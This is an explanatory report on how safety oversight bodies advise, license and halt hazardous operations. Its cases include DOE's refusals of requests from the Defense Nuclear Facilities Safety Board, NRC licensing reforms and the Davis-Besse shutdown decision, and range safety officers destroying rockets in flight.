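The Board had the stronger claim to decide what it needs to see, because the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The Department had tried to take over that decision in a 2018 order, and Congress responded by narrowing the Secretary's grounds for refusal. The amended law also forbids the Board from publishing "deliberative process information" that it receives. Congress would hardly have needed that rule if the Department could withhold such information from the Board.

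In the first half of 2026, the Department of Energy explicitly refused eight requests for information from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), according to the Board's July 2026 report to Congress. The report called the Board's access problems the worst in its history. Several of the refusals ended arrangements that had lasted for years. For example, the Board's staff could no longer listen to a regular call about safety across the weapons sites or see the schedule of certain high-hazard experiments in Nevada.

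The Board's staff had begun to review the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A faulty tester could send current into a device. On 11 March the Department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the review, which was still stalled in July.

In November the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, 2026). The White House had not nominated enough people to fill the empty seats (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*, 2026). Even a quick nomination might not help soon. Summers said that he and Lee each waited about two years from the White House's first call to confirmation (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

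### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

NASA's advisory body is older but has weaker legal backing. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA's Administrator appoints up to nine members, who review the safety studies and plans that NASA refers to them and advise the Administrator on hazards and on whether safety standards are adequate. NASA normally answers the panel's recommendations in writing, but no statute sets a deadline for its response, as one does for the Secretary of Energy.

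In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the panel's former chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about space shuttle safety. NASA had put off upgrades to the shuttles and repairs to ground equipment, and Blomberg feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. Less than ten months later the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

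Blomberg did not mention foam, and was more worried about later flights than the next few, so it would be too simple to call his testimony a warning that NASA ignored at the cost of seven lives. A panel with a veto over launches would have needed a reason to stop that particular flight, and a general concern about ageing equipment and tight budgets was not one. The testimony does show how little an adviser can do about a slow decline. The panel could describe the problem every year, and NASA and Congress could still spend the money on something else.

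All nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned in September 2003, after the Columbia accident investigators found that the panel had little influence. The investigators wanted an independent technical authority inside NASA. NASA appointed a new panel, and in 2005 Congress required it to report to the Administrator and Congress every year.

The new panel has sometimes had an effect just by speaking in public. In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight because of a timing error in its software. The following February, a panel member revealed at an open meeting that Boeing had found a second serious software error during the flight and corrected it just before the capsule returned. Without the correction, the capsule might have collided with the service module it had just released. NASA and Boeing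 discussed both errors with reporters the next day. NASA was already investigating the flight, but the panel made the second error public.

### When advice works

The case for advisory boards rests partly on the access they get. For most of three decades, the Department and its contractors gave the DNFSB's staff what they asked for with little argument. The staff sat in on internal planning meetings where managers discussed which repairs could wait. A regulator that could fine those managers or close their plant might have been less welcome, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole gave. But this access depended on the managers' goodwill, and in 2026 the Department withdrew much of it within a few months, sometimes without telling the Board. Advisers who want to keep such access also have a reason to avoid being difficult.

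The duty to answer has also helped, because it forced the Department to publish its reasons for rejecting the tritium recommendation, which the Board's staff could then test. Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the Board's first 20 years, described the Board's authority in that period as "effectively action-forcing". Much of this force came from outside the formal procedure. GAO notes that the Board's power depended heavily on the eminence of its members, and officials told GAO's auditors that the Department might take the Board's letters less seriously if the Board had vacant seats.

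Advice is weakest once a program's leaders have committed to a goal. Congress wants Los Alamos to produce 30 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, each year by 2030. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) says the Board reported in October 2025 that the Department was putting new production capability ahead of overdue safety work at the plutonium building there. Some of the assumptions behind the building's safety case could not be verified. The Board had long wanted a ventilation system that would keep filtering the air after an accident, while the Department preferred passive barriers, which might let some contaminated air escape. More analysis was unlikely to settle this disagreement, because both sides knew what the building lacked and the Department had other uses for the money.

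The Department is answering the Board less than it ever has, while it raises weapons production and rewrites its safety rules. Until 2019 it accepted so much of the Board's advice that a veto might have seemed unnecessary, but those were largely years of cleanup and reduced production, when safety had fewer competing demands.

Publicity can make up for some of an adviser's lack of power, but it helps more with a spacecraft than with a warhead plant. Reporters could question NASA about Starliner the day after the panel spoke. The DNFSB cannot publish classified information, so it may be unable to explain its most serious concerns to anyone outside the government. In the summer of 2026, the board also suspended many of its regular public reports on the Department's operations, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

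## How nuclear regulators license reactors and order shutdowns

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of civilian power reactors in the United States and advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose commissioners decide whether a company may build and run a reactor. When the NRC considers ordering a shutdown, the burden of proof shifts from the company to the NRC's staff, who have sometimes held back even when their own engineers thought a plant should close.

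### From application to operating licence

Most American reactors went through licensing in two steps. The company first got a construction permit for a preliminary design, then applied for an operating licence as the plant neared completion. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a construction permit as a kind of licence, so a company breaks the law if it starts building a reactor without one.

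The Long Mott project in Texas is going through the first step. Its owner applied in March 2025 to build four small gas-cooled reactors that would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant. NRC staff checked the preliminary design, the accident analysis, and the company's finances and technical skills. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), completed in October, found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would have an adequate safety margin. The staff recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a permit.

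The Advisory Committee reviewed the novel parts of the design separately and reported to the commissioners on 16 October. Its advice does not bind them, but the law makes the report public, so commissioners who disagree with it must do so openly.

The next step is a hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for every power reactor's construction permit, even if nobody opposes the project (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). If opponents raise a specific dispute that the NRC accepts, a licensing board hears evidence on it. Once the plant is nearly finished, the company submits its final design, the staff and the Committee review it, and people the plant might affect can ask for another hearing.

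Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. For these licences, the NRC settles most safety questions before construction starts. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks that the plant has been built as the licence describes.

### Fermi 1 and the cost of refusing late

The main legal test of the two-step system concerned Fermi 1, a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers, wanted to build a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Engineers had little experience with this design, and a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both licensed reactors and promoted nuclear power.

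The Advisory Committee was then a body the AEC had set up for itself. In June 1956 it told the AEC there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit in August anyway, and at first kept the Committee's report from the public. The permit let the company build the reactor but not operate it until the AEC made a further finding on safety.

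The U.S. Congress reacted in 1957 by amending the Atomic Energy Act to establish the Committee by statute, with up to 15 members appointed for four-year terms. The amendment required the Committee to review every application for a power reactor. The AEC could still reject the Committee's advice, but it now had to publish the Committee's reports and hold public hearings.

Several unions had challenged the permit, arguing that the reactor would endanger their members' health and property. The AEC held hearings and confirmed the permit in 1959, but a federal appeals court set it aside, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. The judges wanted a firmer finding on safety before construction began.

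In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the construction permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could wait to make its definitive safety finding until it decided on the operating licence. To issue a construction permit, it needed only reasonable assurance that the company could solve the remaining problems. The unions had warned that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a finished reactor. Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court could not assume the AEC would fail to do its duty. Congress had followed the dispute closely and left the two-step procedure in place, which the majority also took as a sign of approval.

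Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. Douglas read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the safety finding before construction. He argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, there would be pressure to approve it, because the owners would want to save their investment and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant.

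Douglas's argument applies even to a regulator whose pride is not at stake. Suppose a reactor costs $100 million to build and will then earn $120 million over its life. Refusing it before construction gives up a profit of $20 million, but refusing it afterwards gives up $120 million. A regulator who weighs costs against risks would therefore accept a much greater danger from a finished reactor than from a proposed one. A combined licence reduces this problem because the main decision comes before most of the spending.

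The AEC licensed Fermi 1 to operate in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed in 1972. The accident confirmed that the AEC had allowed a company to build a poorly understood reactor near two large cities. It did not prove that the Committee had been right, because the designers had added the plate late in the project as an extra safety precaution.

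### Faster licensing since 2025

The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300, 2025) makes the opposite complaint, that the NRC tries to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without counting what the country loses by not building reactors. In the terms used earlier, the President accused the agency of too many wrong stops. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that were later completed. Of the reactors authorized since then, only two have entered commercial operation.

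Licensing is only part of the reason. Both of those reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years behind schedule.

The order, signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to set fixed deadlines in its rules. A final decision on building and operating a new reactor must take no more than 18 months, and a decision on extending an existing reactor's life no more than a year. The NRC may pause the countdown only for the applicant's own failures. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so if the agency takes too long, it pays for the extra work itself.

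A missed deadline does not give the applicant a licence, so the reactor must still wait for approval. The NRC can also refuse an applicant who has not shown within 18 months that the reactor is safe. But staff may hesitate to recommend a refusal while the White House accuses the agency of being too cautious, especially since the administration has fired a commissioner and required White House review of NRC decisions, according to E&E News' *House panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills*.

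The order also requires the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. This protects companies from expensive late changes, which have been a problem for the industry. It also makes the early decision more important, because a flaw the staff miss during a faster review will be harder to correct later.

The order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. A July schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, listed the main rule on reactor licensing for 29 December. Other changes are already in force. Since 15 May, the NRC's April 2026 rule has given commissioners more freedom in how they conduct the mandatory hearings on construction permits. A bill in the House of Representatives would end those hearings when nobody requests one. A supporter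 said the hearings had delayed three unopposed applications, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*.

The NRC said in its account of the first year under the order that rigorous safety regulation and rapid innovation "can, and must, go together". The staff finished the Long Mott review about 18 months after the company applied, which suggests that they can at least keep to the new timetable. It is too early to know whether they missed anything.

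### A smaller role for the Advisory Committee

Executive Order 14300 also required the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee's staff and work to the legal minimum, and to focus it on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* interprets this minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The commissioners can still refer other matters to the Committee.

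On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that writes the Committee's narrower role into its regulations. It is a direct final rule, so the agency skips the usual proposal and the rule takes effect unless it draws significant objections. Comments close on 17 December. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the Committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the Committee's review.

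Congress may go further. A June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would let the Committee propose a review of a licence application but conduct one only if the commissioners specifically asked. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill in September, according to the Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026), and it now awaits a vote in the full House.

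There is a reasonable case for giving the Committee less routine work. If its members read the same documents as the staff and make the same assumptions, a second review of a familiar design will find few new errors. But the June draft would also let the commissioners avoid advice they expect to dislike. In 1956, the AEC's leaders would have had little reason to request an opinion on Fermi 1 that they would then have to publish. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident wanted to keep the Committee "in a strengthened role", according to its *Commission Recommendations*.

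### How a halt order works

To shut down a licensed reactor, the NRC issues an order stating its reasons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, those reasons can be a violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that the Commission considers sufficient. The NRC can therefore order a shutdown even if the licensee has not broken any rule. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath and to demand a hearing.

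The recipient of an ordinary order can usually contest it before it takes effect. Since 1962, the NRC and its predecessor have also been able to issue orders that take effect immediately, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

If a licensee asks the presiding officer to lift an order's immediate effect, NRC staff have five days to reply. The officer can call witnesses but cannot allow subpoenas or pretrial discovery, and generally rules within 15 days. If the officer upholds the immediate effect, that ruling is the agency's final decision on that point.

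The staff need adequate evidence to keep the order immediately effective, which is a fairly low standard. In 2005 an NRC licensing board defined it as evidence that is reliable, probative and substantial, but that need not make the claim more likely than not. In that case the staff had to show that the licensee had violated a requirement, and that the violation was wilful or dangerous enough to need immediate action. At the later hearing on the order itself, the staff must meet the ordinary civil standard, showing that their case is more likely true than not.

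Under the regulation on orders, those that require changes to a plant's approved design or procedures are also subject to the NRC's "backfit" rule, which generally requires the agency to show that a change would improve safety substantially and justify its cost. The rule makes exceptions for changes needed to meet existing requirements or to protect the public adequately, so the NRC's staff can avoid a cost-benefit argument by showing that a plant falls short of adequate protection.

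### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 31 March 1987, the NRC issued an immediate order requiring Philadelphia Electric to shut down one of the two working reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and keep both closed. The other was already closed for refuelling. A week earlier, the NRC had received a report that control room operators were sleeping on duty. Its investigators found that operators, especially on the night shift, had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive for months.

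The NRC concluded that the plant was unsafe even though no equipment had failed, because the people responsible for responding to a fault might be asleep when it happened. Both reactors stayed closed for about two years or more while the company replaced senior managers and retrained its operators. In 1988 the NRC fined the company $1.25 million.

The evidence at Peach Bottom was unusually easy to act on. Witnesses could describe operators sleeping on duty, nobody could defend it, and the NRC did not need to calculate the probability of an accident. Philadelphia Electric could hardly have justified waiting another seven weeks to correct the problem and retrain its operators.

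### The order that the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse

The evidence was harder to interpret at Davis-Besse, a reactor in northern Ohio run by FirstEnergy. The water that cools its core contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A steel lid about six inches thick, called the reactor head, closes the top of the vessel, and a thin stainless steel lining protects its underside. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head and support the control rods.

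In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. On 3 August the NRC asked the operators of all 69 reactors of this general type about their nozzles. It recommended that operators of the 12 reactors at greatest risk inspect the nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. The date was not a legal requirement, as an NRC official stressed in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002).

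By November, the operators of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so, and the NRC had given the eleventh 19 extra days, which left only Davis-Besse. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it closed the plant for refuelling on 30 March 2002. It sent photographs from earlier inspections, but they were too poor to convince the NRC's staff. Inspections had found cracks in all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer.

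According to the NRC Inspector General's report *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to the agency's top manager on 16 November. The director had the authority to sign such orders. The covering memorandum called it "unacceptable" for the plant to run beyond 31 December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. The draft went to the commissioners on 21 November, and the director could have issued the order from 29 November.

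On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list the same day. It offered to shut the plant down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, keep backup safety systems available by doing less maintenance on them while the plant was running, and assign an operator to respond to a leak.

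The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer. When the manager in charge asked whether to accept it or issue the order, three people voted for the order. The manager then asked whether they expected a nozzle to blow out or any other serious event to occur before 16 February. All agreed that this was unlikely. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC never issued the order.

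The second vote shifted the burden of proof. According to the draft order, FirstEnergy had not shown that it was safe to keep operating, but by the end of the meeting the staff were asking whether anyone could show that an accident was likely. An engineer could reasonably think both that the company had failed to prove its case and that the plant would probably run for another few weeks without an accident.

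FirstEnergy closed Davis-Besse on 16 February 2002 and found cracks in five nozzles, none of which was about to fail. During repairs in early March, workers found that boric acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the full six inches of steel. Only the lining, about a third of an inch thick, still held in the water. It had bulged and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

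### Why the NRC did not use its power

The Inspector General found that the NRC could legally act when it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, but many of its staff wanted certainty that FirstEnergy had broken a rule. The plant's licence allowed no leaks through the nozzles. In its own analysis, the company estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the NRC could not get the proof it wanted without shutting down the plant to inspect it.

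The choice of date made the order harder to defend. The staff had picked 31 December because it gave companies five months to find inspectors and equipment. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be more dangerous on 5 January, the staff had no good answer. The danger from a growing crack increases gradually, so any deadline will look arbitrary if someone asks about the day after it. The staff would have done better to argue that FirstEnergy had already had enough time to inspect.

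Some officials were also reluctant to issue an order that the company might fight. One told the Inspector General that the agency tried to make sure it would win. But FirstEnergy did not plan to fight. Its president had told the reactor office's director that the company would close the plant voluntarily before 31 December if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced, and that offer was confirmed by the director. A telephone call would have been enough to close the plant.

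The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part" by a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's losses. Cutting unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the NRC's official goals, and its staff knew that an early shutdown would be expensive. They also had practical reasons to wait. One engineer thought there were only two sets of the inspection equipment in the country, and FirstEnergy could not get replacement fuel before mid-February. GAO found no records that supported or refuted the Inspector General's conclusion.

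GAO put more weight on the lack of rules for this kind of decision. The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, so the staff borrowed guidance for reviewing licence changes. That guidance listed five safety principles but did not explain how to weigh them. The staff told the commissioners' assistants that FirstEnergy's plan did not explicitly meet four of the five principles, and then accepted it. They kept no record of who attended the meeting on 28 November or how people voted. The NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation of its decision.

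The staff's risk estimate should also have made them more cautious. They put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370. Together, these give a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year, roughly as high as the estimated risk from all other causes at the plant. The guidance generally ruled out any change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. For the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC put the risk at 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its guidance on relaxing safety requirements.

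NRC officials replied to GAO that the extra risk was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. Their decision is easier to defend if the estimate of that risk was right. By the stopping rule explained earlier, when the odds of an accident are 1 in 200,000, risking a needless $10 million shutdown is worthwhile only if an accident would cost at least about $2 trillion. But GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion of the reactor head. They also thought that a proper analysis would have shown too much uncertainty for the estimate to be of much use.

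FirstEnergy's promises did less for safety than they seemed to. One NRC official told GAO they were "window dressing", because running the reactor slightly cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow the cracks. NRC staff did value the promise of a dedicated operator, but after approving the plan they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

### What the inspectors had missed

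Even with better shutdown rules, the NRC would have judged the wrong danger, because its staff were looking for cracks that could eject a nozzle rather than for corrosion. GAO found that there had been several earlier signs of corrosion. Inspectors at the plant knew about boric acid on the reactor head and in clogged air filters, but did not realize what it could mean. The NRC had rarely carried out its routine inspections of corrosion control programmes, and ended them in 2000. It rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it gave Davis-Besse less attention than other plants in the region.

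The leak was too small to exceed the NRC's limit on unexplained leaks. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons of water a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. French regulators had taken nozzle cracks more seriously and required thorough inspections at every refuelling. The NRC knew about the French experience but did not think corrosion was an urgent problem.

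The cavity at Davis-Besse is also a reason to be careful about limiting the Advisory Committee to novel questions. The plant had a familiar design, and the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. The danger came from slow damage that people had stopped looking for. An independent group might have noticed it if it had kept reviewing older plants, but that is far from certain, since the Committee had a wider role in 2001 and did not prevent the problem.

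FirstEnergy had also given the NRC inaccurate information. A jury later convicted David Geisen, a former employee at the plant, of making false statements to the agency. In January 2006 the NRC issued an immediately effective order barring Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years. A licensing board lifted the ban in August 2009 because the NRC's staff had not proved that Geisen knew the statements were false. His conviction did not settle this, since the jury might have based it on deliberate ignorance, which did not violate the NRC's rule. Geisen had by then been out of the industry for more than three and a half years, so an immediate order can be in force for years before it is reviewed at a full hearing.

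### The NRC's reply

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) answered the Inspector General on behalf of all the commissioners. They accepted part of one finding, agreeing that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises. They called the other four findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

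According to Meserve, the staff considered costs only after agreeing that the plant could run safely until February. The August bulletin had always allowed companies to justify a later inspection. The NRC drafted the order in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and would have issued it without absolute proof of a leak. The cracks turned out to be within the range that the staff had predicted. Meserve thought it unfair to judge the staff's decision by a cavity that nobody at the NRC knew about.

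Meserve was right about the cracks and about hindsight. The staff had good reasons to think that no nozzle would blow out before February, and none did. But his reply does not explain how FirstEnergy's offer resolved the objections in the draft order. On 21 November the agency's top manager told the commissioners that the NRC intended to shut down the plant. Eight days later the director accepted a plan whose benefits the staff had not analysed in writing. The Inspector General's criticism of that change does not depend on the condition of the reactor head.

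FirstEnergy had wanted to run the plant until 30 March, but it agreed to stop six weeks sooner once it knew that the NRC had a draft order ready. The final date fell almost exactly halfway between the NRC's deadline and the company's, as often happens in a negotiation, although the condition of the reactor head did not depend on what either side wanted.

GAO recommended in 2004 that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed and complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions (NRC 2004). Without such guidance, the next official with a draft shutdown order and incomplete evidence would again have to decide how much proof was enough.

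The NRC found it much easier to insist on safety after Davis-Besse had closed. On 13 March 2002 it sent FirstEnergy a letter listing the steps it expected before the plant reopened, including getting the agency's approval (NRC, May 2002). FirstEnergy had to show that the reactor was fit to run and that its managers no longer put production ahead of safety. The staff had been unwilling to close the plant seven weeks early on strong but incomplete evidence, but once it was closed they kept it shut for two years.

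## How range safety officers destroy a rocket in flight

A flight control officer may have a few seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff took almost two weeks to decide against closing Davis-Besse. The launch range therefore has to make nearly every other decision beforehand. A range is a launch site together with the land, sea and airspace that its rockets cross. The US Space Force runs two, one in Florida and one in California, each through a unit called a Space Launch Delta.

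### Approving the flight

Each delta's safety office, known as Range Safety, reviews the flight plan and every hazardous part of the rocket. Under Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), this office decides whether a rocket needs a flight termination system, approves the system's design and tests, and checks its installation. The rocket's owner pays for the work and must also give Range Safety a way to block the launch if critical equipment fails or conditions don't meet the rules.

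The planned path must keep falling stages and other expected debris away from land. Range Safety then estimates the "expected casualties", the average number per launch if the same launch were repeated many times. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) defines a casualty as an injury that requires a night in hospital, or worse. On the Space Force ranges, the limit for the general public is one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face an individual risk above one in a million.

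Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of going astray and would then hurt an average of 0.5 people if nothing stopped it. That comes to 10,000 expected casualties per million launches, 100 times the limit. A termination system that fails once in 1,000 attempts cuts the figure to 10, not counting injuries from the debris of rockets it destroys.

The manual's goal for the equipment on board is also one failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row to prove that by testing alone, so they also rely on design rules. No single fault may disable the system or set it off by accident, and the system must tolerate two faults.

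The delta's commander, or the vice commander for operations, decides every waiver that affects public safety. For a government launch, the commander can accept a risk above the limit because of national need. Above 1,000 expected casualties per million launches, the head of Space Systems Command must be notified, and above 10,000 that officer must also approve the launch. Commercial launches also need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the commander cannot accept extra risk on the FAA's behalf. Neither agency can overrule the other's refusal of a waiver, so a company needs both to agree.

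NASA spent more than two years trying to keep explosives out of the Apollo spacecraft, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch sites. The Air Force, which then ran the Florida range, insisted that every stage carry a destruct system. NASA's engineers in Houston feared that the charges might explode during docking or be set off by a stray signal. The range's safety office proposed severe restrictions on Apollo flights if the spacecraft flew without the charges.

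NASA also argued that a 120-pound destruct system would need about 1,700 pounds of extra thrust. In September 1964 the general in charge of the national ranges overruled the safety office and told the Florida range to accept a waiver. The decision came four years before anyone flew to the Moon, so nobody had to settle the dispute during a countdown.

### Watching the flight

The delta's vice commander for operations provides the flight control officers and must ensure they are certified. Range Safety writes the rules these officers apply, in consultation with the rocket's owner. It also watches the officers practise before each mission.

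In the Apollo years, the officer's console showed the rocket's position and the point where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Destruct lines on the map marked how far this impact point could stray from the planned path before it endangered life or property. The officer did nothing while the impact point stayed inside the lines. Officers watch the impact point because a fast rocket's wreckage can land on a city even if the rocket is still over the ocean when its engines stop.

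The officer's display lags slightly behind the rocket. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), a review of the two ranges, found that computers typically needed several seconds of radar data to estimate a rocket's velocity. If the rocket turned suddenly, the real impact point could be hundreds of feet from the one on the screen. According to the review, such small errors mattered little, because debris from an explosion even 10 to 15 seconds after liftoff would cover an area many thousands of feet across.

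The range needs at least two independent sources of tracking data. Data from the rocket's guidance system is fast and precise, and can reveal a failed stage separation three or four seconds sooner than radar. But a faulty guidance system may steer the rocket off course while its data shows a normal flight. During a Minuteman missile test in March 1990, the guidance data indicated a safe flight while the impact point was moving rapidly away from the planned path. Staff therefore check guidance data against another source early in the flight.

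The flight can continue if one tracking source fails, but if all of them fail, the officer has reason to destroy the rocket even if nothing suggests it has strayed. A halt order usually requires evidence of danger, whereas here the officer needs evidence of safety to let the rocket continue.

Under that rule, officers sometimes destroy a good rocket. In May 2017, safety officials ended the flight of Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket about four minutes after it launched from New Zealand, because ground equipment had lost its data. Rocket Lab later traced the problem to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment and found no fault in the rocket that would have endangered anyone. The officials had followed their rules correctly, even though the flight did not need to be stopped.

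### The arm and destruct commands

When a rocket crosses a destruct line, the officer sends two commands. On the Saturn rockets of the Apollo programme, an arming signal shut down the engines and prepared the explosives. After a built-in delay, a second signal set off small charges that split the propellant tanks. The propellants then mixed and burned in the air, so the rocket did not hit the ground with full tanks. Each powered stage carried two receivers in case one failed.

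Other systems only shut down the engines and leave the rocket whole, which scatters less debris. Some rockets also carry a wire or cord that triggers termination automatically if two stages separate too early. On a crewed Saturn, the escape system would have pulled the astronauts' capsule clear of the explosion.

After a mission fails, the rules may let an officer leave a stray rocket flying so that engineers can collect more data, until the rocket would put the public at unacceptable risk or is about to go beyond control.

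The rocket's owner has no authority over the officer at this stage, because the officer belongs to the range's chain of command. A 1963 agreement between NASA and the Defense Department confirmed that the Air Force's authority over flight safety also covered NASA's rockets. The officer's commander could in principle object, but would have only seconds to do so.

### Autonomous termination

Autonomous systems move the decision to destroy a rocket from the range safety officer to computers on board. Engineers load the flight rules into these computers before launch, and the computers track the rocket and apply the rules during flight. SpaceX has used such a system on its Falcon 9 rockets since 2017.

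Autonomous systems mainly help the ranges by allowing more frequent launches. The Florida delta's commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a launch needed about 16 range systems with a human officer and about five with an autonomous system. With a human officer, staff also had to reconfigure the command equipment for every launch, which limited how often rockets could fly. Space Systems Command expected to free 13 people once every launch company had switched, and the Space Force set a 2025 target for the switch.

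An onboard system can act when nobody on the ground can reach the rocket. In January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage of its Starship rocket about eight minutes into a test flight. From then on, an officer might not have been able to end the flight by radio. The stage broke up roughly three minutes after contact was lost, and SpaceX concluded that the onboard system had triggered by itself.

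When software replaces the officer, the range loses a person who might notice a danger that the rules do not cover. Software applies only the rules its engineers gave it, and an error in those rules can affect every rocket that uses them. But officers were already supposed to follow flight rules closely, so replacing them removes less judgment than it might seem to. The more important judgments come earlier, when somebody decides where the lines go and whether the software is reliable enough. Range Safety can accept analysis and rigorous fault testing as proof that no single software fault will disable the system. The people who accept that proof now hold most of the power the officer used to have.

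### How often it works

From 1988 to November 1999, officers at the two US ranges issued 22 destruct commands during 604 launches, about one for every 27 launches. Fourteen of the commands went to missiles rather than space rockets. The National Research Council called the safety record excellent and described total failures of a termination system as "extremely rare".

That good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Many rockets exploded or broke apart before the officer could react, so the command often made no difference. Twenty-two commands are also far too few to show that a system fails only once in 1,000 attempts.

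The first full test flight of Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, exposed a fault in its destruct system that earlier tests had not. SpaceX launched the rocket from its private site in south Texas on 20 April 2023, with nobody aboard. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost height and began to tumble. The onboard system sent the destruct command and all the charges fired as designed, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds afterward. It broke up over the Gulf of Mexico almost four minutes into the flight, and the debris hurt nobody.

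The termination software and detonators had worked, but the charges had not done enough damage to break up such a large rocket quickly in thin air. The forty-second delay could have been dangerous if the rocket had been heading towards people, and it mattered little only because the rocket was over water. The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight in November. On that flight, the system destroyed the upper stage after a fire had led the engines to shut down.

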